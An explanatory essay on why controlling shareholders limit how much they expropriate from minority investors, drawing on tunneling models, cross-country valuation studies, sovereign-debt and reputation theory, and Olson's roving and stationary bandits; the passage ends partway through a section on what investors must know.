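# Why controlling owners refrain from expropriating minority investors

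## What can controlling owners take, and why is restraint a puzzle?

A controlling owner, or controller, is the person, family or group whose votes decide what a company does. The other shareholders, called minority investors, have a claim on the company's profits but cannot control it, though together they sometimes own most of it. The controller can often transfer the company's wealth to itself, and in many countries the courts do little to stop it. Yet many controllers in those countries take much less than they could, pay dividends, and continue to sell shares to outside investors. Economists and lawyers have offered several explanations, including the controller's own shareholding, its need for more capital, its reputation, and its fear of the press or the tax authorities.

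Companies with a controller are the normal case in most of the world. La Porta, Lopez-De-Silanes and Shleifer (1999), in *Corporate Ownership Around the World*, traced the ultimate owners of large companies in 27 wealthy economies and found that families or the state typically controlled them, except where the law protected shareholders very well. With a much bigger sample of 42,700 listed companies in 127 countries, Aminadav and Papaioannou (2019), in *Corporate Control Across the World*, found a controlling shareholder in more than 75% of companies in Russia and the Czech Republic, and in fewer than 30% in the United States and the United Kingdom. More recent figures come from the OECD's *Global public markets and corporate ownership*, a survey by an organisation of mostly rich states. At the end of 2024 the three largest shareholders together held over half the equity in 44% of listed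 companies worldwide, in 17% of American ones and in 71% of Latin American ones. (Three large shareholders need not vote together, so this measures concentration and only hints at control.)

### Votes and profits

A share usually carries a right to part of the profits (a cash-flow right) and a right to vote (a control right). The controller's part of the profits is its cash-flow stake, written α.

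An owner's share of control can be larger than its share of profits. Suppose a family owns 55% of a holding company, and the holding company owns 55% of a manufacturer. The family controls both companies, but its share of the manufacturer's profits is 55% of 55%, or about 30%. This arrangement is called a pyramid, and each further layer reduces the family's share of profits without reducing its control. Shares with extra votes have a similar effect, as do cross-holdings, in which companies in the same group own shares in each other. Kang (2018), in *Optimally Restrained Tunneling*, considers a controller who runs a company while owning 10% of it.

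In *A Survey of Corporate Governance*, Shleifer and Vishny (1997) explain why the people who run a company have so much discretion. No contract with investors can cover everything that might happen, so somebody must have the right to decide in the cases it leaves out. That right ends up with the managers because investors do not know the business well enough to decide, which is why they handed their money to someone else. Shleifer and Vishny write mostly about managers, but their argument also applies to controlling owners, who are typically top managers too.

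Private benefits of control are the gains that a controlling owner does not share with other shareholders. Some are money, while others, such as prestige and political influence, take little or nothing from the minority. Share prices give a rough idea of their size. Some companies have two classes of shares with the same dividends but different votes, and any difference in price is what buyers will pay for the votes and the private benefits that come with control. In the studies that Shleifer and Vishny collected, this premium averaged 82% on the Milan stock exchange, 45.5% in Israel, about 20% in Switzerland and 6.5% in Sweden. In the United States it was very small, except when rivals were fighting for control of a company.

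### How tunneling works

Controlling owners expropriate other investors when they take wealth that belongs to those investors. The best-studied form is tunneling, a term from the Czech Republic of the 1990s that likens the removal of a company's assets by insiders to carrying them out through an underground passage. Johnson, La Porta and colleagues (2000), in *Tunnelling*, use the term for transfers of assets and profits to whoever controls the company. They exclude bad management, jobs for relatives and unwise investment, which may cost shareholders just as much.

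Suppose a controller with a 30% cash-flow stake in a company makes it sell goods worth 100 for 60 to a second firm, which the controller owns outright. The second firm resells the goods for 100, so the controller gains 40 there. The company loses 40, and the controller bears 30% of that loss, or 12, as a shareholder. Its net gain is 28, which equals the loss to the minority investors, who own the other 70%. In general, a controller with a cash-flow stake of α that moves an amount T in this way gains (1 − α)T at the other investors' expense. In this calculation, its own stake is its only reason to hold back.

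Often the second firm also has outside shareholders. In Kang's example, the controller owns 51% of company A and 10% of company B, and sets prices between them to favour A. If this moves 40 from B to A, the controller gains 20.4 through A and loses 4 through B, while B's other shareholders lose 36. A's minority investors gain 19.6, so they have little reason to complain.

In the 1980s, an Italian court heard a case similar to the first example. A Swiss company called Sarcem owned 51% of Marcilli, a machinery maker, and two individuals owned the other 49%. According to Johnson and colleagues, the two alleged that Sarcem made Marcilli sell abroad only through Sarcem, took too large a markup on the goods, paid for them late and overcharged for its services. The court declined to appoint an investigator. It considered the dealings consistent with the policy of a group of companies and did not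 examine whether the prices were fair to the minority.

A controller can also enlarge its share of a company without moving any assets, such as by issuing new shares cheaply to itself or buying out the minority at a low price. Volkswagen, which held 75% of the carmaker Audi, bought out a small Audi shareholder at 145 marks a share. Two weeks later it paid a bank 220 marks a share for a 14% block. Germany's highest court refused to hear the small shareholder's complaint, reasoning that a controller owed the minority no duty of loyalty. Germany and Italy both have working courts, and Johnson and colleagues chose such cases to make the point that much tunneling is legal.

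The worked example also understates the difficulty for minority investors, because everyone in it knows that the goods are worth 100. Enriques (2024), in *Related Party Transactions*, describes a company whose laboratory has begun a product that the company cannot afford to finish. The controller offers to buy the project. It may well be the best buyer, because it understands the work, while an outsider would fear that the project would fail. To judge the price, a minority investor would have to estimate what the unfinished project was worth to the company, and whether a third party would have paid more, after subtracting the cost of finding one. Many deals between companies and their controllers are honest and useful, but a dishonest deal can look the same on paper.

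### Why anyone hands over the money

Given all this, it is strange that outside capital exists. Outside capital is money that a company raises, as shares or debt, from people who do not control it. Shleifer and Vishny contrast these investors with skilled employees, who can leave and take their skills with them if the company cheats them. Investors have nothing more to contribute once they have paid: "Their investment is sunk and nobody—especially the managers—needs them." The people in charge therefore seem to have no reason to give anything back. Yet investors hand over enormous sums and usually get something back. By the OECD's count, non-financial companies already listed on a stock exchange raised 5.9 trillion dollars by selling more shares between 2014 and 2024.

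Competition between producers may shrink profits, but it does not stop the people in charge from keeping the profits that remain. If a company could rent its machines by the minute at a market price, there would never be much to steal. But real factories are built for a specific use, and somebody has to pay for them years before they earn anything.

The share price does not explain restraint either. Investors who expect tunneling pay less for the shares, and Enriques points out that someone who bought at such a discount has, in a sense, been compensated in advance. This explains why people buy shares in companies with greedy controllers, but not why the price is above zero. If investors expected the controller to take everything, they would pay nothing for the shares.

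Russia in the early 1990s came close to that. The state gave citizens vouchers to exchange for shares in the companies it was privatising, so the market price of a voucher implied a price for each company. Shleifer and Vishny later summarised a calculation by Boycko, Shleifer and Vishny (1993), which found that Russian manufacturers sold for about $100 per employee, compared with about $100,000 in the West. Russian wages were about a tenth of Western ones, so a proportional gap in company values would have been tenfold. The actual gap was a thousandfold, which leaves a 99% discount after adjusting for wages. The discount on oil companies was similar, with Russian ones selling for under 5 cents per barrel of proven reserves and Western ones for $4 to $5.

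Lack of money among buyers cannot explain this. Perhaps $15 billion had left Russia in 1992 alone, and foreigners were free to bid. Boycko and colleagues asked why no foreign carmaker would pay $3 million for a fifth of the truck manufacturer ZIL when these companies were paying billions in eastern Europe. They answered that buyers expected others to take the firm's value before shareholders could. Workers would take a share through wages and benefits, managers by selling assets to their own private businesses, and the government through taxes, regulation and possibly renationalisation.

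Shleifer and Vishny treat the 99% discount as an upper bound on theft by insiders. They warn that state predation is surely an important part of the discount and poor management probably a part too, but they do not estimate how much each contributes. After President Yeltsin defeated the parliament in October 1993, the price of a voucher doubled to more than $20, which Boycko and colleagues read as a sign that property had become safer. Investors evidently did fear the state, but doubling a price from 1% of the Western benchmark still leaves a discount of 98%.

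Later studies often measure such discounts with Tobin's q, the market value of a company divided by the replacement or book value of its assets. A company will have a low q if its investors expect the controller to steal from them, but also if its managers are honest but incompetent, so researchers cannot identify the cause from a low q alone.

### Reputation, gullibility and law

Shleifer and Vishny consider two explanations for why outsiders would finance a company even if they had no power over it. One is that the people who run the company repay current investors to build a reputation, so that others will lend to it or buy its shares later. Shleifer and Vishny think reputation explains much of outside finance, but probably not all of it.

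The other explanation is that investors are too optimistic. They buy because they expect the price to rise, and give little thought to how the company will pay them. The extreme case is a Ponzi scheme, in which the promoter pays early investors with the money of later ones. Millions of Russians subscribed to one called MMM, which spent the proceeds on television advertising. Milder cases are much more common. Investors with hardly any legal protection financed most of the world's railway booms. Shleifer and Vishny also cite evidence that companies in several countries tend to issue shares when prices are high, sometimes after inflating their earnings, and that the buyers do badly in the long run. In June 1997, weeks before the Asian financial crisis began, they suggested that optimism lay behind part of the equity boom in East Asia.

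Investors' over-optimism clearly explains some share issues, but it doesn't explain why controllers later return money to shareholders, for example by paying dividends. Shleifer and Vishny reject the theory on slightly different grounds. They doubt that investors generally pay for worthless securities, and they argue that securities have real value because managers can expropriate only limited wealth. This is a fair reply to the over-optimism theory, but it assumes the limit on expropriation that needs explaining.

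Their main answer is the law. Investors receive rights in exchange for their money, above all the right to vote on important matters, and can go to court if the people in charge violate them. This restraint is strong in some countries, but in much of the world courts step in only for gross abuses, such as striking shareholders' names off the register. Enriques concludes that rules against tunneling fail without expert courts or committed regulators, and that even these need help from an independent financial press and social norms against the practice. Aminadav and Papaioannou find that controllers are more common where company law gives shareholders less scope to act against managers who abuse their position. This correlation may not be causal, but it means that the legal remedy tends to be weakest where controllers are most common.

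Kang asks why controlling owners in a country with bad laws would take only part of a company's assets when they could take them all. He distinguishes "roving" controllers, who loot a company once, from "stationary" ones, who take a little each year and keep it alive. The terms come from the economist Mancur Olson, who applied them to bandits and kings. In Kang's account, stationary controllers hold back out of self-interest, because they expect to gain more from future dividends and skimming than from looting the company now.

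The result depends on the controller's patience, which economists express as a discount factor, δ. This is the value today of one unit received next period. It lies between 0 and 1 and is higher for more patient people. Receiving 10 a year forever, starting next year, is worth 10δ/(1 − δ) today. If δ is 0.9, that is 90, so a controller who could seize 100 now would do so. If δ is 0.95, it is 190, and the same controller would keep the company going instead.

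## How far does the controller's own stake restrain it?

Kang's stationary controllers hold back because they expect to gain from the company in later years. A controller that cares only about this year owns part of whatever it leaves in the company, but if moving the money costs nothing, it does best to take everything, even with a stake of 90%. In the earlier example, a controller with a 30% cash-flow stake came out 28 ahead, and it would have gained twice as much by moving twice as much. To explain why a controller would take some of the money and leave the rest, economists add a cost of taking that rises with the amount taken.

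### A model with one period

*Corporate governance in the Asian financial crisis* (Johnson, Boone and colleagues, 2000) gives the simplest version, which *Propping and Tunnelling* (Friedman, Johnson and Mitton, 2003) restates. A company holds an amount of money, I. The controller takes S for itself and invests the rest in a project that returns R for each unit invested, so R = 1.2 means a profit of 20%. The controller receives its share α of the proceeds.

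Taking S costs the controller S²/2k, because it may need to set up intermediary companies, for example, or run the risk of a lawsuit. Taking twice as much costs four times as much. The number k measures the ease of taking, so a high k means that the controller can take a given amount cheaply. (Friedman and colleagues call k the strength of the legal system, which is confusing, because in their own formula a higher k makes stealing cheaper.) The controller's total payoff is

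αR(I − S) + S − S²/2k.

One more unit taken is worth 1 to the controller. In exchange it gives up αR, its share of what that unit would have earned in the company, and pays an extra cost of S/k. It stops when these two losses add up to 1, which gives

S = k(1 − αR).

The formula requires k to be no larger than I, so that the controller never takes more than the company has, and R to be no larger than 1/α, so that it never takes a negative amount. Suppose that the company has 100 and that k is 40. The controller then takes the following amounts:

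| Cash-flow stake | Good year (R = 1.2) | Bad year (R = 0.8) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 16 | 24 |
| 20% | 30.4 | 33.6 |

In a good year, the controller with a 50% stake takes 16 and leaves 84 in the company, which grows to 100.8. Minority investors receive half of that, 50.4, instead of the 60 they would have received if the controller had taken nothing. They lose 9.6, but the controller gains only 3.2. The other 6.4 is wasted. Half of it is the cost of taking the money, and half is the profit the 16 would have earned in the company. With a 20% stake, the controller gains 11.6 and minority investors lose 29.2.

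A controller with no stake would take 40, and a stake of α reduces that amount by the fraction αR. In a good year, a 50% stake reduces it by 60%, but a 10% stake, like that of Kang's controller, reduces it by only 12%, to 35.2. The controller's stake is therefore a poor explanation of restraint at the bottom of a tall pyramid, where a family may have full control and a tiny share of the profits.

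Making theft harder can restrain the controller much more. If k falls from 40 to 10, a controller with a 50% stake takes 4 instead of 16. If k stayed at 40, the controller would take that little only if its stake rose to 75%.

Controllers also take more in bad years, when money left in the company earns less. The amount taken rises by 8 for the controller with the larger stake, but by only 3.2 for the one with 20%, which was already taking most of what it could in good years.

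Reputation and future financing play no part in this model. The controller sees R, which outside investors never observe, then takes money from the company, invests the rest and collects its share. The model ends there, so investors have no later chance to refuse to buy its shares. Friedman and colleagues later add debt and further periods, which can give a controller a reason to put its own money into a company, but the formula above needs only a stake and a cost of taking money.

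The prediction about bad years depends on when the controller takes the money. In a similar model by La Porta, Lopez-de-Silanes and colleagues, in *Investor Protection and Corporate Valuation* (2002), the controller diverts a share of the profits after the project has paid off. It no longer sacrifices any return by taking, so R drops out of its decision and it diverts the same share in good years and bad. The two models agree about the stake. A controller with a larger one takes less, and the difference matters most where the law makes taking easy. (La Porta and colleagues also use the letter k, but theirs measures how well the law protects investors, so it runs the other way.)

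### Company values in 27 countries

Nobody can directly observe how much controllers take (S) in a large sample of companies, so La Porta and colleagues looked at what outside investors would pay for shares. If a larger stake makes a controller take less, minority shares should be worth more, and the company should have a higher Tobin's q.

The study covered 539 companies, made up of the 20 largest non-financial companies with a controlling shareholder in each of 27 wealthy economies (19 in Israel). Most of the data came from 1995 and 1996. The study counted anyone with more than 10% of the votes as a controlling shareholder, and traced ownership through chains of companies to calculate that person's share of the profits, which averaged 29%. It measured legal protection in two ways. The first was whether a country's company law came from English common law, which tends to protect shareholders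 better, or from continental European civil law. The second was a score from 0 to 6 for specific rights, such as voting by post.

After allowing for sales growth, La Porta and colleagues found that q was about 0.28 higher in common-law countries than in civil-law ones. The median q was 1.20 across civil-law countries and 1.37 across common-law ones. The controller's stake mattered much less. An increase in the stake from 20% to 30% was associated with a rise in q of 0.026 in civil-law countries and 0.016 in common-law ones. When they used the shareholder-rights score instead of legal origin, the rise was about 0.05 where protection was weak and 0.03 where it was strong. The effect was larger under weak protection in both cases, as the models predict, but the difference was not statistically significant. They describe the effect of the stake as small.

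On the first set of estimates, raising a civil-law controller's stake from zero to 100% would add about 0.26 to q, roughly as much as moving the company to a common-law country. This extrapolates a linear relationship much further than the data justify, but it gives a rough idea of how the two effects compare.

A small effect does not refute the model, however. In the worked example, an increase in the stake from 20% to 30% reduces the amount taken in a good year from 30.4 to 25.6. The value of the company to outsiders rises from 0.84 to 0.89 per unit of money in it, a gain of about 0.06. So the model predicts an effect of about the size that La Porta and colleagues found, even when the controller can take a large part of the company. (The example's k of 40 is arbitrary, so this shows only that the two are compatible.)

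La Porta and colleagues may also have understated the effect because they studied the largest companies in each country. These companies attract public scrutiny and often list their shares abroad, which may restrain their controllers whatever their stakes. When the researchers looked only at the 422 companies with a single large shareholder, the effect of the stake was bigger.

### More shares also bring more votes

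The formula treats k as fixed, but a controller that buys more shares usually gets more votes with them. It becomes harder to remove and may find it easier to take what it wants, which economists call entrenchment. Suppose a controller raises its stake from 20% to 30% in a good year, and its extra votes raise k from 40 to 50. It will now take 32 instead of 30.4, so the larger stake has made the minority investors worse off.

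Morck, Shleifer and Vishny (1988) found that the value of American companies first rose and then fell as managers' shareholdings increased. One interpretation is that managers with enough shares to block a takeover could pursue their own benefit. This is difficult to test with American data because managers' share of votes mostly matches their share of profits. La Porta and colleagues had a similar problem, because in their sample the controller's share of votes exceeded its share of profits by only 10 percentage points on average.

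East Asia has more companies in which the controlling owner's share of the votes differs from its share of the profits. In *Disentangling the Incentive and Entrenchment Effects of Large Shareholdings*, Claessens, Djankov and colleagues (2002) studied 1,301 listed companies in eight East Asian economies in 1996, excluding Japan, banks and regulated utilities. They measured control by the smallest stake in a chain of ownership. If a family owned 11% of one company, which owned 21% of another, they counted the family as controlling 11% of the second company's votes and being entitled to about 2% of its profits. They then compared these figures with the ratio of each company's market value to its book value, a measure similar to Tobin's q.

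Companies were worth more when their largest shareholder had a bigger cash-flow stake. A stake one standard deviation larger was associated with a valuation ratio 0.091 higher, or 6.4% of the average. Companies were worth less when the largest shareholder's share of votes far exceeded its share of profits. A gap one standard deviation wider was associated with a ratio 0.076 lower, a fall of 5.3%. This seemed to come mainly from large gaps. Companies with a gap above the median of about 15 percentage points had a ratio 0.126 lower, while smaller gaps had no statistically significant effect.

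How a controller enlarges its stake therefore makes a big difference. By these estimates, the ratio is 0.073 higher when a controller has ten percentage points more of both votes and profits, as it would after buying ordinary shares. If only its share of profits rises by ten points, the gap between votes and profits also narrows by ten points, and the ratio is 0.176 higher. A family could do this by buying out the other shareholders of a holding company in the middle of its pyramid. Studies of shareholdings that don't separate votes from profits will tend to mix these cases and understate how much the stake restrains a controller.

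The pattern varied by economy and by type of owner. A wider gap between the controller's share of votes and its share of profits went with lower company values in all eight economies, though the result was statistically significant only in Hong Kong, Indonesia, Malaysia and Thailand. A larger stake went with higher values in six economies and lower values in Taiwan and Singapore. The Taiwanese result was not statistically significant, and the Singaporean one came from state-controlled companies. When Claessens and colleagues excluded these, a larger stake went with higher values in Singapore too, though only weakly. The gap went with lower values in family-controlled companies and, to some extent, in state-controlled ones, but not significantly where the largest shareholder was a bank or another company without a controller of its own. The managers of such institutions may have fewer ways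 to divert money to themselves.

Both measures are rough, because Claessens and colleagues could trace only listed companies. At the end of 1996, only 14 of Samsung's 55 affiliates were listed. The unlisted Samsung Life Insurance held shares in other Samsung companies, so the family's control over those was greater than the data showed.

They also considered whether bad management could explain the low values, because a family at the top of a tall pyramid might be unable to supervise everyone below it. But in more than two-thirds of companies with concentrated ownership, the managers came from the controlling family, and the results were similar whether managers were family members or outsiders.

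Joh's study of about 5,800 Korean companies fits the formula less neatly. Claessens and Fan (2002), in *Corporate Governance in Asia*, report that Joh found profits were lower the more the controller's votes exceeded its stake, and that this relationship was stronger in years of low economic growth. The formula predicts more taking in bad years, but it also predicts that controllers with large and small stakes will behave more alike in those years. In the worked example, the difference between them falls from 14.4 in the good year to 9.6 in the bad one. If tunneling was the reason for the low profits, something outside the formula must have made controllers with small stakes especially harmful in bad years.

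### Does a large stake make a company valuable?

All these studies compare different companies at about the same time. A founder who knows that a company has excellent prospects will want to keep a large part of it, and may sell most of a mediocre one. Investors would then pay more for companies with large controlling stakes even if the size of the stake had no effect on how controllers behaved.

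La Porta and colleagues assume that the controller's stake is given, on the grounds that ownership changes slowly and mostly reflects the history of the company and its founding family. They had no instrument, which would be something that changes a controller's stake but has no other connection with the company's value. As a partial substitute, they compared each controller's stake with the average in its own country. The effect remained, but was statistically significant only at around the 10% level. This makes it less likely that the result merely reflects differences between countries, but it doesn't rule out the possibility that founders kept larger stakes in better companies.

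Claessens and colleagues discuss a different possibility, in which a controller sells part of its stake because the shares are overpriced, keeps its votes, and then sees the price fall. They reply that owners do not change their holdings quickly or often enough for this. That is a reasonable answer for short-lived mispricing, but not for a founder who chose the size of the stake years ago, when the company first sold shares, and has kept it since. In their survey, Claessens and Fan accept that the East Asian study managed to measure votes and profits separately but did not settle the question of causation.

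There is also some evidence that causation runs the other way. Chang jointly estimated the effects of ownership and performance on each other in about 400 companies belonging to Korean business groups. According to Claessens and Fan, Chang found that performance explained ownership, but not the reverse. Chang interpreted this to mean that controllers used inside information to buy shares in their group's more profitable or faster-growing companies, and transferred profits to other companies in the group through internal deals. If so, a high stake is partly a sign that the controller expected the company to do well. Similarly, companies with a large gap between the controller's share of votes and its share of profits may have low values because controllers hold few shares in companies they expect to do badly.

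Other selection effects could hide some of the stake's influence. Stulz argues in *The Limits of Financial Globalization* (2005) that insiders have to keep substantial equity where outside investors have most to fear from them and from the state. Controllers in La Porta and colleagues' sample did own more in civil-law countries, averaging 32% compared with 25% in common-law ones. If large stakes are most common where expropriation is easiest, and the researchers' measures of legal protection don't fully account for this, large stakes will look less effective than they are.

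These biases work in opposite directions, and nobody has measured either well enough to say which is larger. The case for a causal effect is partly theoretical, since a controller that owns more of a company loses more by taking from it. The East Asian finding on votes and profits also supports a causal effect, because the theory that founders simply keep good companies does not by itself explain why extra votes go with lower values. Chang's account does explain this, at least for Korean groups. These comparisons support a modest effect at most.

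### How much should a controller keep?

Even if a larger stake reduces taking, the best size for that stake may depend on whether the company borrows. In *Optimal Ownership and Capital Structure with Agency Conflicts* (2025), Hu, Yang and Zhu conclude that a controller should own as much as possible of a company without debt, but they reach a very different conclusion for a company that borrows.

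In one model, the controller owns a share of the company and also diverts a fixed fraction of its earnings after interest and tax. The company can expand once, at a fixed cost, and the controller decides when. The controller pays a share of this cost equal to its stake, but collects a larger share of the additional earnings because it gets both its dividends and the money it diverts. It therefore expands the company too early. The only ways to prevent this are to end the diversion or to have the controller own the whole company, so if the company has no debt, the controller should sell no shares.

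Debt instead makes the controller wait too long to expand, because shareholders pay the full cost while part of the benefit goes to creditors, whose loans become safer. Some eagerness to expand is useful here because it offsets the delay, and a controller with a very large stake would have too little of it. In the baseline case, which assumes that the controller diverts 1% of earnings, the best stake is 9.75%. The controller then pays 9.75% of the cost of expanding and receives 10.65% of the additional earnings.

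The answer depends on how much the controller diverts. Hu and colleagues cite an estimate by Morellec, Nikolov and Schürhoff (2018) that private benefits of control were 2.6% of free cash flow at the median company in a sample of 12,652 from 14 countries. If the controller in the model diverted 2.6% of earnings and nothing else changed, its best stake would be about 22%. The answer also depends on taxes. The company borrows because interest is tax-deductible. Without that deduction it would issue no debt, so the controller should again keep everything.

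A stake of 9.75% gives the best investment timing, but that does not mean it is enough to restrain a controller from tunneling. In the baseline model, the controller diverts 1% of earnings whatever its stake. Bad timing also costs the company only 0.02% of its value at the best stake and level of debt. Hu and colleagues also try a version in which diversion falls from 1% to zero as the controller's stake rises from zero to 100%. A smaller stake is then enough to get the timing right, because each extra share the controller keeps also reduces what it diverts.

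## When does needing more outside capital make restraint pay?

In the one-period model, investors cannot respond, but most companies last for many years, and many need more outside money as they grow. A controller that takes everything this year may find next year that nobody will lend to it or buy its shares. It must therefore weigh one large gain now against a series of smaller gains that depend on investors' trust. Economists call this a repeated game.

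### One large gain or many small ones

Suppose a controller could loot its company today and gain 100. If it holds back, it gains 20 a year, starting now, for as long as the company needs outside investors. The 20 can include dividends, modest tunneling and anything else the controller would lose if investors stopped supplying money. Each year, the need continues into the next year with probability q.

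Next year's 20 is worth 20δ today, where δ is the discount factor, but the controller will receive it only with probability q, so it counts for 20δq. The payment a year later counts for 20(δq)², and so on. The whole series is worth

20/(1 − δq).

This is at least 100 if δq is at least 0.8. For a controller with a δ of 0.9, the value of restraint depends on q as follows:

| Yearly probability that the need continues (q) | Expected length of the need | Value of restraint today |
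|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 20 years | 138 |
| 0.90 | 10 years | 105 |
| 0.85 | 6.7 years | 85 |

The company and the amount the controller could take today are the same in all three cases, but the controller holds back in the first two and loots in the third. An uncertain need for capital has the same effect as impatience. A controller with δ below 0.8 would loot even if it were certain to need investors forever.

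A controller also has more reason to loot when there is more to take. If the amount available were 150 instead of 100, δq would have to be at least 0.867 to prevent looting, and even a controller that expected to need investors for 20 years would loot.

The formula assumes that the controller gets nothing once the company stops needing investors. This makes sense if the company's business is dying, but a company can also stop needing investors because it has become rich. Suppose that the controller could still take 100 then. With q at 0.85, waiting would now be worth 143, so the controller would hold back while the company needed investors and loot it afterward. Any controller with a δ of at least 0.8 would do the same, however briefly the company needed investors. The probability q would then affect only how soon investors lost their money. Investors who foresee this may refuse to invest,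 a problem called unraveling.

### Why governments repay

Economists first made this argument about governments. Eaton and Gersovitz (1981), in *Poor-Country Borrowing in Private Financial Markets and the Repudiation Issue*, point out that bankruptcy law stops a private debtor from shedding its debts while keeping its assets, but a government can often do this. Courts in the lenders' countries tend to treat foreign states as immune, and creditor countries rarely sent troops to collect debts even before 1929. Lenders' one important threat is to refuse to lend again.

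A country that borrows after a failed harvest and repays after a good one could consume more in a good year by refusing to repay, and its gain from refusing grows with its debt. But it would then have to get through every later crop failure without a loan. Lenders can therefore limit the debt to an amount at which the country would still lose more than it gained by defaulting. This limit is higher for a country whose income swings widely, because it needs credit more. If the swings are also unpredictable, however, the country is more likely to be poor when its debt comes due, so lenders may have to be more cautious.

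The argument requires lenders to know how much the country owes to everyone else, since its temptation to default depends on its total debt. If they are willing to postpone payment in bad years, they also have to distinguish bad luck from bad management. The basic version also assumes a very harsh punishment, in which a country that defaults can never borrow again. Eaton and Gersovitz explain that lenders could not simply charge a defaulter more interest, because a borrower that does not intend to repay does not care about the rate.

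Some of their results also apply to companies. If a country plans to borrow for a few years and never again, it will default as soon as its repayments exceed its new loans, so rational lenders will not lend to it at all. A fast-growing country may have little incentive to repay because it doesn't expect to need credit later. Growth could weaken the restraint on a company's controller in the same way. A country also has less to lose by defaulting if it can get through bad years on its own, for example by holding gold or building irrigation dams. The closest equivalent for a company is a large reserve of retained profits.

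The historical evidence that default permanently shuts countries out of borrowing is weak. At the end of 1935, Latin American borrowers were behind on interest on 77% of the dollar loans that Americans held. Private lenders then lent little to the governments of poor countries until the 1970s. This long gap isn't clear evidence of punishment, because rich governments and international agencies were lending to these countries in the meantime, so they had less need of private loans. More recently, countries that defaulted have usually been able to borrow again fairly soon.

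Short punishments may not deter looting. In the earlier example with q at 0.95, investors would have to refuse money to a looter for at least nine years, including the current one, to make looting unprofitable.

### Why a new lender would refuse

It is also unclear why a new lender, who lost nothing in the default, would turn away a borrower offering a good rate. Diamond (1989), in *Reputation Acquisition in Debt Markets*, argues that a lender would turn away a company because its default reveals what kind of borrower it is.

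In Diamond's model, lenders see only whether a company has defaulted before, not how it invests or how much it earns. Some companies can invest only in safe, profitable projects, some only in risky projects that lose money on average, and some in either.

Suppose a company in the third group borrows 100 and owes 105. The safe project returns 130, so the company keeps 25. The risky one returns 180 half the time and nothing otherwise. Its average return of 90 is less than the loan, but the company keeps 75 if the project succeeds and loses nothing if it fails, for an average gain of 37.5. If this is its last loan, it will choose the risky project. Unlike tunneling, this choice moves no assets out of the company, but both benefit the people in control at investors' expense.

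Now suppose a company that defaults can never borrow again, and that future access to credit is worth V. The safe project is then worth 25 + V and the gamble 37.5 + V/2, so the company will choose the safe project if V is above 25. At a higher interest rate, V must be larger to deter the company from gambling. If it owed 120 instead of 105, V would have to be above 40.

New companies pay high rates because lenders can't distinguish them from companies that have only bad projects. High rates make gambling more tempting and reduce V, since future loans will be expensive too. A new company may therefore gamble at first. Over time, the companies with only bad projects default and drop out, so lenders charge lower rates to those with clean records. A surviving company then has a reputation worth protecting, so it switches to safe projects until it nears the end of its borrowing life. If there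 are few bad borrowers, a new company may choose safe projects from the start.

This is discouraging for countries with weak investor protection, because reputation restrains new companies least in markets with many bad borrowers, where investors in those countries may need that restraint most.

In the model, lenders don't have to coordinate to refuse to lend to a company that has defaulted. A company with only safe projects never defaults, so a default proves that the borrower is one of the other kinds, and each lender avoids those because lending to them would lose money.

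But lenders in Diamond's model have another protection besides reputation. They can force a company that does not pay into liquidation, which destroys whatever its project earned, so the borrower can't default and keep the money. Shleifer and Vishny use this model to illustrate why reputation is probably not the whole explanation for outside finance. Shareholders have a further problem, because a company owes them no fixed payment that it could visibly miss. In a later model by Gomes, a controller builds a reputation by paying dividends.

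### Roving and stationary controllers

Kang's distinction between roving and stationary controllers comes from a theory about how governments began. In *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development*, Olson (1993) was trying to explain a puzzle from China in the 1920s, when warlords ruled much of the country. The warlord Feng Yu-hsiang taxed the people in his territory heavily, yet they seem to have preferred him to the roving bandits he fought, who robbed people and left.

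In Olson's account, a roving bandit takes everything because he has no stake in what his victims produce later. People who expect this produce little, so there is soon little to steal. A stationary bandit takes a predictable share of people's income every year and keeps other thieves away. His subjects therefore have a reason to work and save, and he collects more in the long run. He will also pay for public order if it raises his tax revenue by more than it costs. Olson compares him to a rancher who protects and waters his cattle.

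The stationary bandit still tries to take as much as it can. It raises taxes until a further increase would shrink the economy enough to reduce its revenue. In Olson's example, it stops at a tax rate of one third because the last dollar it collects reduces the country's income by three dollars, which costs it a dollar in lost taxes. It does not consider that its subjects would be better off with a lower rate.

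Kang argues that controlling owners in countries with weak courts behave similarly. Kang cites the Russian oligarchs of the 1990s as roving controllers and the families behind South Korea's large business groups as stationary ones. If a stationary controller expects to receive D in dividends and to tunnel E next year, and both grow at rate g, staying is worth (D + E)/(r − g), where r is the controller's annual discount rate.

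Suppose that D is 4, E is 6 and r is 12%. If the company grows at 4% a year, staying is worth 125, so the controller would not loot it for 100. If growth slows to 1%, staying is worth only 91, so the controller would loot it. This can happen even if the investors' behavior and the controller's patience have not changed.

How much a stationary controller takes depends on how investors respond. Suppose that they would supply 100 to a controller that took nothing, and one unit less for every percentage point of their money that they expected it to take. A controller that took 90% would attract 10 and get 9. It does best by taking 50%, which gives it 25 of the 50 that investors supply. This controller is restrained only in comparison with one that takes everything, and its investors still lose half of their money. (Real investors would want a return, and this example leaves out any profit that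 might give them one.)

Kang adds that controllers also value the prestige and influence of running a large company. If every unit of capital in the example were worth an extra 0.2 to the controller in prestige, its best rate would fall to 40%. The controller would take slightly less money, 24, but control a company of 60 instead of 50. Prestige can also stop a controller from looting altogether, because a looter has no company left to run. In Kang's own example, a controller that could either loot $100 million or stay for an income worth $70 million stays if it values the prestige at more than $30 million.

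The comparison with bandits has a serious weakness, however. Olson's subjects have to work every year or there is nothing to tax, whereas existing shareholders' money is already sunk. Kang assumes that looting destroys the company, so a looter gives up all of the company's future income. But a controller may be able to take everything from its investors and keep the business running, either by moving the business to a firm it owns outright or by buying out the minority at a very low price. In that case, the controller's need for new money might still protect the minority, but its interest in the company's future would not.

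Olson's bandit also needs a long horizon to show restraint. A ruler who cares only about the next year will seize any asset worth more than a year's taxes on it, so his subjects have good reason to wish him a long life. A ruler who cares about his heir has a longer horizon still. Kang makes the same argument about family companies, whose controllers expect to pass them on to their children, but accepts that incompetent heirs or quarrels between siblings can turn the family from a stationary bandit into a roving one.

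The blog post *Are stationary bandits better?* (Marginal Revolution, 2006) objects that Olson treats the stationary bandit as something like a profit-maximiser, which does not describe Stalin or Mao. The same objection applies to controlling owners. An owner who wants prestige may treat investors well to attract their money, but may also waste that money on expanding the company.

### What investors have to know and do

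A need for outside capital restrains a controller only if investors find out what the controller has taken, remember it, and can refuse to supply more money. Gilson (2007), in *Controlling Family Shareholders in Developing Countries*, sets out similar conditions for trade between companies that cannot rely on the courts. A company must expect to make more deals, though not necessarily with the same partners. Its future partners must agree on what counts as cheating and be able to find out whether it has cheated.

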